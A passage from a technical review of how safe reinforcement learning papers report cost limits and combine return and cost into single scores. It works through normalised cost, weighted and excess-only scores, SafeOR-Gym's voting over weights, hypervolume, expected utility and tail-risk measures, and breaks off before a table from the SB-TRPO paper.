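Researchers can test a method at three cost limits by training a separate model for each limit or by training one model that takes the limit as an input. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included results from both approaches in one table in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RCDT, extends CDT with a penalty on cost and extra weight on recorded episodes that combine high return with low cost. They trained one RCDT model per task and changed only its target cost at test time. For most comparison methods, including BEAR-Lag, they followed the usual practice of training a separate model for each limit. They took some of the comparison methods' scores from earlier papers.

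RCDT has the harder job here, so an equal score would count in its favour. But Bai and colleagues also say that the protocol "directly validates" RCDT's ability to adapt to new limits without retraining. An average can't validate that, because a model whose behaviour didn't depend on its target could get the same score. On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks RCDT's average is 0.99, just low enough to pass. Either its cost came within 5 per cent of all three limits, which would be remarkably precise control, or it exceeded at least one of them. Its average over 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 0.95, which counts as safe, though it scored between 1.62 and 2.46 on four of them.

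### One strict limit

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, used a single cost limit for each suite, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two. They describe this as following the standard DSRL protocol, so readers have to check the limits to notice that it differs. Their method, FOCAL, estimates from the data whether a violation is still avoidable in each situation. It optimises for reward where one is and for a small violation where one isn't.

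Testing at a strict limit is a good way to find violations that DSRL's average can hide. Koirala and colleagues had already noted that CDT often exceeded its limits, "especially under smaller cost thresholds", but their table has only averages. Keswani and colleagues used a limit of 10, and CDT's cost on the easier Goal task with the Car robot was more than three times that. FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks.

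The drawback of using a single limit is that it gives only one operating point per task. For the simulated swimmer, FOCAL had zero cost and a return of 0.13, while LSPC had a return of 0.62 within the same limit. The table doesn't show whether FOCAL would do better if it were allowed more cost. Averaging over seeds can also hide a violation. On the harder Goal task with the Car robot, FOCAL's normalised cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have been at about 1.9 and the other two near zero.

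### Why the tables don't line up

All five papers report a "normalised cost" for CDT on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and a reader might easily copy the figures into one table:

| Paper | Limits | Tasks | CDT's average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20, 40, 80, averaged | 15 | 1.01 |
| Koirala and colleagues | 20, 40, 80, averaged | 11 | 0.85 |
| Bai and colleagues | 20, 40, 80, averaged | 17 | 1.09 |
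| Wachi and colleagues | 20 and 40, separately | 4 | 0.13 and 0.36 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 10 | 9 | 3.65 |

The highest figure is 28 times the lowest, but little of that difference is due to progress in safety. Wachi and colleagues' four tasks are all velocity tasks, on which CDT has very little cost. CDT averages 0.85 on Keswani and colleagues' nine tasks in DSRL's full results. If its costs had stayed the same, dividing them by 10 instead of 34.3 would have raised that average to 2.9. The rest of the gap probably comes from rerunning CDT with a different target.

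The effect of the divisor is clearer in the results for FISOR, a method that aims for zero violations. Its returns in Koirala and colleagues' table and Keswani and colleagues' table match to two decimal places on all 17 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks, so both tables probably describe the same runs. Yet its normalised cost on the drone corridor task is 0.16 in one table and 0.55 in the other. Dividing a cost of 2.75 by 17.1 gives the first figure, and dividing it by 5 gives the second.

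The choice of tasks can affect the average even more. FISOR averages 0.39 on Keswani and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 3.81 on Bai and colleagues', even though Keswani and colleagues used a stricter limit. Four Circle tasks, which only Bai and colleagues included, account for 87 per cent of the total behind the higher average.

### Requested cost against achieved cost

To show whether a method follows its cost limit, Wachi and colleagues plotted the cost the policy incurred (vertical axis) against the requested cost (horizontal axis). Points on the diagonal use the whole allowance, points above it are violations, and points below it leave some of the allowance unused. A flat line means that the incurred cost does not change with the requested cost. For CDT, they found violations on one task, excessive caution on another, and both on a third.

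Their results at limits of 20 and 40 give two points on this plot for every method and task, after multiplying each normalised cost by its limit:

| Method and task | Cost at limit 20 | Cost at limit 40 | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, car driving in a circle | 19.6 | 39.6 | 0.99 |
| COptiDICE, walker | 35 | 36 | 1.33 |
| CPQ, drone corridor | 0 | 96 | 1.21 |
| CDT, ant walking in a circle | 45 | 32 | 1.51 |

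CDT followed the limit almost perfectly with the car, but with the ant its cost fell when the limit rose. COptiDICE and CPQ have similar averages, but COptiDICE's cost hardly changed, while CPQ's rose from zero to more than twice the looser limit. DSRL's table marks COptiDICE as safe on the walker, with an average of 0.74. If its cost was constant there too, it was about 25, over the strictest limit of 20.

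The reason CDT can miss its target lies in how it works. At the start of an episode, a user enters a target return and a target cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost so far, so a target cost of 20 becomes 17 after three unsafe steps. The model then predicts the action that went with such remaining totals in the recorded data. Bai and colleagues point out that this training treats cost as a number to match, when a limit is really a ceiling. They also derived a bound on the mismatch between target and result, proportional to

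$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, over starting situations, that the recorded behaviour produces the target pair of return and cost. If $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the bound becomes about 25 times looser. Asking for a high return at a low cost is therefore least reliable where the data contain few such episodes, which is often where a safer policy would be most useful.

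Wachi and colleagues argue that the mismatch changes smoothly with the target, so a user can measure it and correct for it. Their method, PLS, starts a trained CDT model with cautious targets. It runs 20 episodes at a time, estimates the cost of nearby targets with a margin for error, and tries only those whose estimated upper bound on cost is within the limit. PLS met both limits on all nine tasks, whereas every baseline exceeded a limit on at least one task. The comparison somewhat favors PLS, because it could test its settings in the environment and the baselines couldn't. But PLS and the CDT baseline use the same kind of network, so PLS's advantage over CDT is good evidence that calibrating the targets helps.

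Separate rows for each cost limit also show that PLS did worse on one task when the limit was looser. In the task where a four-legged ant runs along a corridor, PLS had a return of 0.78 at a limit of 20 and 0.70 at a limit of 40. Any policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so the return should never fall when the limit rises. Either PLS stopped searching too early or the difference is due to chance.

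A plot of requested against achieved cost doesn't show return, so a method could lie exactly on the diagonal and still earn very little. It needs a plot of return against cost beside it. Wachi and colleagues also kept the target return fixed at that of the best recorded episode. A lower target might have reduced some of the costs.

### Better summaries

A short table can include more than two averages. These figures combine Wachi and colleagues' nine tasks and two limits, which makes 18 tests per method:

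| Method | Average return | Average normalised cost | Limits met, of 18 | Worst normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | 0.76 | 0.56 | 18 | 0.96 |
| CDT | 0.74 | 0.68 | 15 | 2.23 |
| CPQ | 0.00 | 0.55 | 15 | 3.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.45 | 1.65 | 9 | 6.60 |

The last two columns show that CPQ is not safer than PLS, despite its very slightly lower average cost. It broke three limits and in one case had three times the permitted cost.

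Both extra columns have weaknesses. The share of limits met treats a cost of 20.1 under a limit of 20 as a complete failure, and a robot that never moves can score 18 out of 18. The worst normalised cost depends on a single result, so it tends to get worse as a benchmark adds tasks, even if the method is equally good on all of them. Strict limits also have more influence on both the worst and the average normalised cost, because exceeding the limit by 10 gives a normalised cost of 2 at a limit of 10 but only 1.25 at a limit of 40.

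The best reason to average results over cost limits is to keep the table short enough that people will read it. With a row for every limit, DSRL's table would need 114 rows, each with results for seven methods. Averaging also smooths out some of the noise from having only three seeds per limit, and it reliably reveals clear failures. For example, CPQ's average of 12.51 on the harder Button task with the Car robot shows that it was clearly unsafe.

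These are good reasons to print an average in the main text, but not to use it as a pass mark. The number of limits met and the worst normalised cost would add only two columns per method, and the full set of rows would fit in a small file. All of these come from the same results as the average, so reporting them takes no further training.

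## Weighted-Lagrangian scores and other single numbers

An average over cost limits still leaves each method with two numbers, and the method with the higher return often has the higher cost as well. Some authors settle the matter by subtracting cost from return. The simplest version is the linear score,

$$S_\lambda = R - \lambda C,$$

where $R$ is a method's return, $C$ is its cost and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, in units of return. In a multiplier sweep agents train to maximise this quantity, and here it ranks them afterwards. The Weights & Biases score from the opening section is a linear score with a bonus added. Its weights of 75 on reward and 200 on side effects price one side effect at about 2.7 units of reward.

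The excess-only score charges only for cost above the limit $d$:

$$E_\kappa = R - \kappa \max(0,\; C - d).$$

A score that penalizes only cost above a limit treats costs of 3 and 24 alike when the limit is 25, which fits the saturation argument. The author has to choose both the limit and the penalty weight $\kappa$ for exceeding it.

### Small breaches of the limit

With $d = 25$ and $\kappa = 1$, a method with a return of 24 and a cost of 27 scores $24 - 2 = 22$. A method with a return of 20 and a cost of 25 scores 20, so the infeasible method ranks higher. Any $\kappa$ above 2 reverses the order, because the penalty for the two units of excess cost is then larger than the four units of extra return.

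The $\kappa$ needed to rank the feasible method first depends on the two methods being compared. If the infeasible method's cost were 25.1, $\kappa$ would have to be above 40. No single value ranks feasible methods first in every comparison, so an author who wants that ranking should adopt it as a rule.

Readers sometimes want a softer ranking. On Goal with the Car robot, OmniSafe's TRPOLag exceeded the limit by 1.8 and earned twice PPOLag's return. The excess-only score ranks TRPOLag higher until $\kappa$ reaches about 7.7, and a reader can decide whether that penalty weight is reasonable.

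A penalty weight can be high enough to train an agent to stay within the limit but too low to rank feasible agents above infeasible ones. In the warehouse at a limit of 25, the best feasible policy mixes the two routes and has a return of 7.43. At $\kappa = 0.2$ the mixture scores 7.43, the fast route 7 and the slow route 4. An agent that maximised this score would choose the mixture and stay within the limit. But in a table containing only the two pure routes, the fast route would rank first even though it exceeds the limit.

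### The price at which two methods swap places

Suppose method A has both a higher return and a higher cost than method B. Their linear scores are equal when $R_A - \lambda C_A = R_B - \lambda C_B$, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{R_A - R_B}{C_A - C_B}.$$

Below this price A wins, and above it B wins. The excess-only score has the same formula with excess in place of cost.

In the Safety Gym averages, CPO's return is 0.453 higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's and its cost rate is 0.381 higher, so their ranking reverses when the weight on cost is $0.453/0.381 = 1.19$. Because Ray and colleagues measured return and cost rate relative to plain PPO, a weight of 1 means that giving up all of PPO's return would be a fair exchange for avoiding all of its cost. An author could defend a weight of 1 or 1.5, but CPO scores higher than TRPO-Lagrangian at 1 (0.138 to 0.066) and lower at 1.5 (−0.185 to −0.067).

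The same calculation works for the whole table, here with a motionless robot added at a return of 0 and a cost rate of about 0 (moving obstacles might occasionally hit it):

| Price of cost | Highest linear score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.87 | TRPO |
| 0.87 to 1.19 | CPO |
| 1.19 to 1.25 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Above 1.25 | The motionless robot |

TRPO-Lagrangian beats CPO at every weight above 1.19, but above 1.25 both have negative scores and the operator would do better to leave the robot switched off. A ranking that omits the motionless robot doesn't show this. In such a ranking, PPO-Lagrangian would come first at weights above 4.55, with a score far below zero.

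Switching from the linear score to the excess-only score can also change the winner. Ray and colleagues' violation measure, which is already an excess over the limit, is 0.593 for CPO and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. With $\kappa = 1$, the excess-only score is 0.191 for CPO and 0.313 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so TRPO-Lagrangian wins. CPO won on the same training runs under the linear score with $\lambda = 1$ on cost rate.

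A table of price ranges takes no more room than a column of scores, and it doesn't require the author to pick a price.

### A ranking with a price of 1,000

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, ranked methods by the excess-only score, which they call the penalised return. They focused on soft constraints, where a violation, such as using more energy than planned, is undesirable but not catastrophic. They also pointed out that people often set limits wrongly. For example, a product manager may ask for a metric to drop by no more than some percentage without knowing whether that is possible.

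The experiments therefore included tasks on which no policy could both do the job and meet the limit. An excess-only score can still rank methods on such tasks. One of the four tasks was to swing up and balance a pole, and the other three were to make different simulated bodies walk. Each task was run at several limits and four levels of difficulty, with eight seeds. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the highest possible return was 1,000.

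All the methods built on D4PG, a learning algorithm for continuous movements. Plain D4PG ignored the constraint. RC-D4PG used an adaptive multiplier, and four other versions kept the multiplier fixed. Calian and colleagues' own method, MetaL, adapts the multiplier and also learns how fast to change it. They set $\kappa = 1{,}000$:

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
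| D4PG | 927.66 | 0.49 | 432.70 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 677.93 |
| Fixed multiplier, 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641.41 |
| Fixed multiplier, 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 511.70 |
| RC-D4PG | 648.42 | 0.17 | 478.60 |
| Fixed multiplier, 10 | 385.42 | 0.18 | 208.57 |
| Fixed multiplier, 100 | 314.93 | 0.20 | 118.50 |

Calian and colleagues justify $\kappa = 1{,}000$ by noting that returns can't exceed 1,000, so they are "essentially weighing equally" performance and constraint satisfaction. Whether the weighting is equal depends on the units of cost. The costs appear to be shares of an episode's steps, in which case $\kappa = 1{,}000$ subtracts one unit of return for each extra unsafe step. If they had counted steps instead, they would have needed $\kappa = 1$ to get the same ranking, and $\kappa = 1{,}000$ would have subtracted 1,000 units for each extra unsafe step.

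Calian and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the exact penalty weight. Subtracting the penalised return from the return and dividing by 1,000 recovers the excess to more decimal places. With those figures, D4PG wins at weights below about 26, MetaL from there to about 3,350, the fixed multiplier of 1 from there to roughly 12,900, and RC-D4PG above that. MetaL would therefore still come first if their weight of 1,000 were tripled or divided by nearly 40. This range is more reassuring than the very small p-values they report for MetaL's lead, because those tests apply only to a weight of 1,000.

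The overall average mixes two situations. MetaL and RC-D4PG performed about equally well on the easiest settings, where the limits were attainable. MetaL did better when the limit was impossible to meet. In that case, RC-D4PG kept trying to meet the limit and its return collapsed, while MetaL's multiplier settled at a fixed value and its agent continued with the task. Continuing is sensible when the limit is on energy use, but when the limit is on injuries, an operator would want to know that it can't be met, and an agent shouldn't get a higher score for carrying on.

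### Scores that use each method's own multiplier

Linear scores aren't comparable across Lagrangian methods if each score uses the final value of $\lambda$ that its own method learned in training. Suppose two methods both finish with a return of 20 and a cost of 25, but one ends with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the other with $\lambda = 2$. Their scores are 7.5 and −30, although their returns and costs are identical.

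Subtracting $\lambda(C - d)$ instead of $\lambda C$ fixes that case, since both methods are at the limit and score 20. At any other shared cost, their scores would still differ. They would score 25 and 40 at a cost of 15, and 15 and 0 at a cost of 35. An adaptive multiplier also keeps rising while cost is over the limit, so an agent that stayed over the limit without changing its behaviour would score worse the longer it trained.

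Some methods have no multiplier. OnCRPO, for example, switches between raising return and lowering cost. The learned multiplier is useful for diagnosing a training run, but ranking methods requires using the same weight on cost for all of them.

### Points that no price selects

On a plot of return against cost, points with the same linear score lie on a straight line with slope $\lambda$. The best point is the last one this line touches as it slides towards the top left. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline that a string pulled tight around all the points would make. A point in a dent below the hull never has the best score, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

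Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use this argument against fixed weights in language-model training. They trained models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and changed the weights during training. In their main plots, this produced better frontiers than fixed weights did. But they also found that models learn some objectives faster than others, so fixed weights waste effort on objectives that have stopped improving. Changing the weights could help for that reason alone, even on a frontier without dents.

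In safe reinforcement learning, whether the dents in the frontier matter depends on whether the operator can mix policies. In the coin-flip example, the baseline reached a return of 6 at a cost of 10 and a return of 12 at a cost of 30, and the new method reached 8 at 20. With a weight of 0.3 on cost, both baseline policies score 3 and the new method scores 2. At any other weight, the new method still scores below the better baseline policy. A linear score therefore favors the baseline, as does the coin-flip comparison, where mixing the two baseline policies gave a return of 9 at the new method's cost. This is desirable if only averages matter.

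If the operator can't randomise between policies, a linear score's inability to select some frontier policies is a fault. The side route in the warehouse (return 6, cost 25) is the best deterministic choice at a cost limit of 25, but no linear score selects it. The excess-only score does when $\kappa$ is above 0.267, because it penalises only the cost above the limit.

### SafeOR-Gym and its 101 weights

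An author who doesn't want to choose a single weight can try many and see which method wins most often. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) introduced nine benchmark environments from operations research, the study of planning problems such as scheduling and logistics. Two environments schedule chemical production. The others involve switching power stations on and off, planning new power stations and lines, storing energy on a grid, blending raw materials, managing stock in a supply chain, maintaining compressors and running an air separation plant.

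The first version compared five algorithms with a filter on cost. It kept any algorithm whose cost was within five times the lowest or within 25 units of it, and chose the one with the highest return. Ramanujam and colleagues gave a good reason for not combining return and cost into one metric, which was that their scales can be very different. Ramanujam and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, with eight algorithms and a new procedure:

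1. Discard every algorithm that another one dominates.
2. Scale return and cost so that each runs from 0 to 1 among the algorithms, and compute a weighted score at 101 weights.
3. Name as best the algorithm that has the highest score at the most weights.

With tildes for the scaled values, the score amounts to

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde R - (1 - \alpha)\tilde C, \qquad \alpha = 0,\; 0.01,\; \dots,\; 1.$$

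The main results cover eight settings, including two versions of the compressor task. These are the counts for two of the algorithms, where "reasonably optimal" means close to the return that an optimisation solver achieved, at low cost:

| Algorithm | Feasible | Reasonably optimal | Pareto-efficient | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| SACLag | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that TRPOLag has the strongest overall results, and the table supports this. SACLag's two wins are harder to accept. It met the cost limit in only two settings, and in one of those, the supply chain, all eight algorithms had zero cost and SACLag had the lowest return. At least one of its wins must therefore have come in a setting where it exceeded the limit.

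The published averages show where. In the basic compressor task an agent runs three compressors for a month, schedules their maintenance and can buy extra product from outside. The return is minus the money spent, and the cost limit is 25. SACLag and SACPID, a version with PID control, had identical results there:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Weights won |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | −1,272.61 | 19.85 | 36 |
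| FOCOPS | −1,142.69 | 616.14 | 25 |
| SACLag and SACPID | −274.46 | 11,461.29 | 40 |

SACLag and SACPID rank first even though their constraint cost is more than 450 times the permitted level. The solver needed to spend 1,221.85 to meet every constraint, and they spent less than a quarter of that. Ramanujam and colleagues report that SACLag had the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failures, so it apparently saved money by not doing the work. The filter from the first version would have excluded both algorithms and chosen TRPOLag.

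On the blending task, FOCOPS wins 51 weights and SACLag 50. FOCOPS had a return of 0.01, compared with the solver's 1,800, and SACLag had a cost of over 33,000. The scaling made the near-tie inevitable. SACLag had the highest return and the highest cost, so both of its scaled values are 1. FOCOPS had the lowest cost and almost the lowest return, so both of its values are practically 0. An algorithm whose scaled values are both 1 always ties at $\alpha = 0.5$ with one whose values are both 0, however good or bad they are. FOCOPS won at that weight because its return was 0.01 above the lowest.

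The procedure also produces a winner when every algorithm has failed. In the air separation task, all eight algorithms had costs above 11,000, and the procedure still ranked FOCOPS best. Ramanujam and colleagues say that these costs remain high, but a reader who looks only at the list of winners wouldn't know this.

### Equal weights are a preference

Giving each of the 101 weights one vote looks neutral. Each weight corresponds to a price, however, and the conversion depends on the scaling:

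$$\lambda = \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}.$$

On the compressor task the second fraction is 0.122. In the task's own units, SACLag and SACPID win at cost weights below 0.08, FOCOPS wins between 0.08 and 0.22, and TRPOLag wins at every weight above that. The procedure gives 40 votes to weights below 0.08 and 36 to all weights from 0.22 upwards, though anyone who takes the limit of 25 seriously would choose a weight in the higher range.

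If return had instead been divided by the size of the solver's return, and cost by the limit of 25, TRPOLag would have won at 100 of the 101 weights. SACLag and SACPID would have won only at $\alpha = 1$, where cost doesn't count. This scaling isn't neutral either, but a reader can interpret it because it measures cost against the task's limit rather than against the worst algorithm in the comparison.

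The solver's return also shows how good the best learning algorithm is. In the supply-chain task, that algorithm was OnCRPO, which earned 7,599, while the solver earned 11,266. A simple rule that reorders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low earned 10,949. If returns are scaled between those of the worst and best learning algorithms, OnCRPO still scores 1, the maximum.

### When another entrant changes the result

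Scaling by the lowest and highest values means that two methods' relative positions can depend on a third. Suppose A has a return of 10 and a cost of 20, B has a return of 8 and a cost of 10, and a third method, C, has a return of 0 and a cost of 20. Then D enters, with a return of 0 and a cost of 110. At equal weights the scores are:

| Method | Return | Cost | Score before D enters | Score after D enters |
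|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| D | 0 | 110 | – | −0.50 |

Adding D, a terrible method, moves A ahead of B, though nothing about A or B has changed. D stretches the cost scale from 10 units to 100, which lowers the weight on each unit of cost from 1 to 0.1. A beats B whenever that weight is below 0.2.

This happens with SafeOR-Gym's own results. In the second version of the compressor task, which adds randomness, TRPOLag wins 53 weights and SACLag wins 41. DDPGLag had the lowest return and the highest cost of all eight algorithms. Without it, SACLag would win 50 weights and TRPOLag 46. The Pareto filter doesn't prevent this, because the scaling that reproduces the published wins uses all eight algorithms, including those the filter removes.

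Adding an algorithm can also change the count by taking weights mostly from one rival. In the basic compressor task, FOCOPS won 25 weights, most of which would otherwise have gone to TRPOLag. Without FOCOPS, TRPOLag would have 52 weights and SACLag and SACPID 42. Reporting the price ranges would solve this problem, but fixing the scales wouldn't, because FOCOPS is at neither end of either scale and leaving it out doesn't change them.

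### Hypervolume

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has its own single numbers. They usually score a whole set of operating points instead of one. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that is worse than everything in the set. For one operating point, with a reference cost $c_0$ and a reference return $r_0$, it is the area of a rectangle:

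$$\text{HV} = (c_0 - C)(R - r_0).$$

The hypervolume of several points is the total area their rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. A better frontier covers more area. Unlike a linear score, hypervolume also counts points where the frontier bends inward.

A new method doesn't always deserve credit for raising the hypervolume. With a reference return of 0 and a reference cost of 40, the two baseline policies in the coin-flip example have a hypervolume of 240. Adding the new method raises it to 260, even though a coin flip between the baselines does better on average than the new method.

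The choice of reference point can also decide the winner. Let one method have a return of 5 at a cost of 5, and another a return of 12 at a cost of 30, with a reference return of 0:

| Reference cost | Return 5, cost 5 | Return 12, cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 175 | 120 |
| 100 | 475 | 840 |

The careful method scores higher than the other method with a reference cost of 40 but lower with 100, and the ranking changes at about 48. *Dominance Move* (2017), a paper on comparing sets of solutions, gives an example in which one set scores 44 against another's 40 with one reference point, but 48 against 49 with a different one.

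A distant reference point makes hypervolume favour extreme policies. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example with two quantities to minimise. One set contains only the extremes, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other has four points evenly spaced between them. The middle set has the larger hypervolume when the reference point is (6, 6), by 19 to 11, but the extremes have the larger hypervolume when it is (12, 12), by 119 to 115. In safe learning, the extremes are typically a reckless agent and a motionless one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) also warns that adding one point at an extreme can greatly increase hypervolume even if that point is of little interest to the user.

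A common remedy is to put the reference slightly beyond the worst values in the data. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places it 10 per cent of the range beyond them, using only non-dominated points. When two methods have one point each and neither dominates the other, this rule always produces a tie. In the example above, both areas are 19.25. Here too, the result depends on which methods are compared. If an unsafe agent with a return of 13 and a cost of 100 is added, the reference moves and the second method beats the first by 620 to 84.

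Hypervolume avoids one of SafeOR-Gym's problems. As *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) points out, rescaling an axis multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This holds as long as the reference point is rescaled with the data.

When the points are averages, hypervolume also does not capture differences between episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in a survival game where killing a harmless creature counted as a violation. Some agents learned to stay within a violation budget in each episode. Adding them to the set raised its hypervolume only from 0.0249 to 0.0264. One of these agents killed more than one creature in 0.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 13.8 per cent for an agent that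 maximised a linear score and had a return about 3 per cent higher.

### Expected utility

Expected utility needs no reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. It imagines many users who put different prices on cost, and averages how well the set serves them. For a set $F$ of operating points, and with a price in place of the usual weights, it is

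$$\text{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\max_{(R, C) \in F} (R - \lambda C)\Big].$$

Suppose half the warehouse's users give safety cost a weight of 0.1 and half give it a weight of 0.5. The first group prefers the fast route, which scores 6 for them, and the second prefers the slow route, which scores 1.5. A robot that offers both routes has an expected utility of 3.75, compared with 2.5 for the slow route alone and −2 for the fast route alone. Expected utility is therefore higher when a method offers a useful range of policies, which a score for a single point can't show.

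Papers differ on which policy they score for each user. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the formula above, which gives each user the best policy in the set. *On Preference Coverage Collapse* uses the policy the agent follows when given that user's weights. If the warehouse robot swapped the routes, taking the slow one for the first group and the fast one for the second, the first score would still be 3.75, but the second would be −3.25. *C-MORL* (2024) uses the best policy for methods that store several, and the policy actually followed for single networks that take the weights as an input. This is practical, but it gives methods that store several policies an advantage, because a single network can lose points by following the wrong policy for the weights it receives.

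Researchers must choose the distribution of weights, just as they must choose a single weight. For two objectives, *C-MORL* spaces its weights evenly at intervals of 0.01, which produces the same 101 weights as SafeOR-Gym. Expected utility accounts for how much each user gains, whereas counting wins treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.5. But because each user's score is linear, points below the convex hull still add nothing to expected utility.

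### When the price is known

A single score is the right summary when the cost of a violation is known. If a company pays a fixed refund for each late delivery, subtracting the refunds from revenue gives its actual income, and a frontier plot would not improve on that figure. The linear score suits cases where every violation incurs a charge, while the excess-only score suits cases where charges apply only beyond an allowance, as in an electricity contract that charges extra above an agreed amount.

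SafeOR-Gym follows this principle in its tasks. Its chemical scheduling environments penalize unmet demand by subtracting 1.5 times the price of the missing product from the reward. It keeps a separate cost signal for physical and safety constraints, such as tank capacity, for which it had no market price. However, the weighted score then combines reward and cost, using a weighting that depends on which algorithms took part.

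A weighted score requires a known weight on violations, and the violations must also be interchangeable. Singh and colleagues distinguish budgets for power or bandwidth, where a saving in one episode makes up for an excess in another, from harms that later good conduct can't undo. They consider an average the correct target for such budgets.

Operators often know only roughly how much return a unit of cost is worth. The weights at which the preferred algorithm changes are then more useful than a single score. On the basic compressor task, an operator who is sure that a unit of cost is worth at least 0.3 units of return can choose TRPOLag without settling on an exact weight. An operator whose estimate runs from 0.05 to 0.3 can't choose yet, and a score published at a weight of 0.1 would hide that.

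## What the violation axis counts

An operator who knows what a unit of cost is worth still needs to know what the cost figure counts. The figure is usually an average over episodes, and two policies with the same average can behave very differently.

Suppose two delivery robots each make 100 trips. One has a cost of 10 on every trip. The other has no cost on 90 trips and a cost of 100 on the remaining 10. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use the second pattern in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to show how much an average can hide.

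| Measure | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
| Trips without a violation | 0% | 90% |
| Trips with a cost above 25 | 0% | 10% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of trips | 10 | 100 |

If the robots also have the same return, they sit at the same point on a plot of return against average cost. The erratic robot dominates if the axis shows the share of trips with a violation, and the steady robot dominates if it shows the cost of the worst tenth of trips. The right axis depends on the harm. If any contact with a person causes an injury, the erratic robot is safer, because it hurts people on 10 trips instead of 100. If cost stands for heat in a motor that fails above 25, the steady robot never breaks down and the erratic one breaks down 10 times.

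The share of episodes with no violation is the safety probability. The average over the worst tenth is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at the 10 per cent level. With the costs of $N$ test episodes sorted from lowest to highest,

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{10}{N}\sum_{i > 0.9N} C_{(i)}.$$

### What an average can guarantee

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If each step costs 0 or 1, an average cost of 0.05 per episode therefore guarantees that at least 95 per cent of episodes have no violation. In 1,000-step episodes, an average cost of 25 is compatible with violations in anything from 2.5 to 100 per cent of episodes.

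An author who wants 95 per cent of episodes to be free of violations, but can limit only the average cost, needs a limit 500 times stricter than the customary one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cost function for this purpose but notes that the condition is sufficient, not necessary. A policy with a cost of 100 in 5 per cent of episodes and none in the rest meets the 95 per cent requirement, yet its average cost is 5, which is 100 times the stricter limit.

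A policy that is optimal under an average limit can do very different amounts of damage from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which adds one unit of return and one of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If damage must not exceed 5 in any episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average damage is limited to 5, the optimal policy in the example goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of return and 5 of damage, but the second does no damage in 17 per cent of episodes and more than 10 units in 13 per cent.

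Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compared training on the two kinds of safety measure. Their agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Some earned a bonus for every safe step, while others earned one only if the whole episode was safe. Chen and colleagues varied the size of each bonus, tested the policies over 500 episodes and plotted return against the share of safe episodes. At the same share, the agents with the whole-episode bonus generally had higher returns. These agents had trained on the safety measure used in the plot, so the result is good evidence for training on the measure one cares about, but it doesn't show that they would also have higher returns at the same average cost.

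### Counting only clean episodes

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so a positive cost limit is the wrong target for systems such as a robot that works near people. At each update, SB-TRPO estimates the largest cost reduction that one step could achieve. It requires the step to achieve a fixed fraction β (the safety bias) of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to increase return. CPO, by contrast, devotes the whole step to reducing cost whenever it can't get within its limit.

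Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO at β = 0.75 with ten baselines on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million steps per run. They gave every baseline a cost limit of zero. Besides return and cost, they reported safety probability and "safe reward", which sets the return of any episode with a violation to zero:

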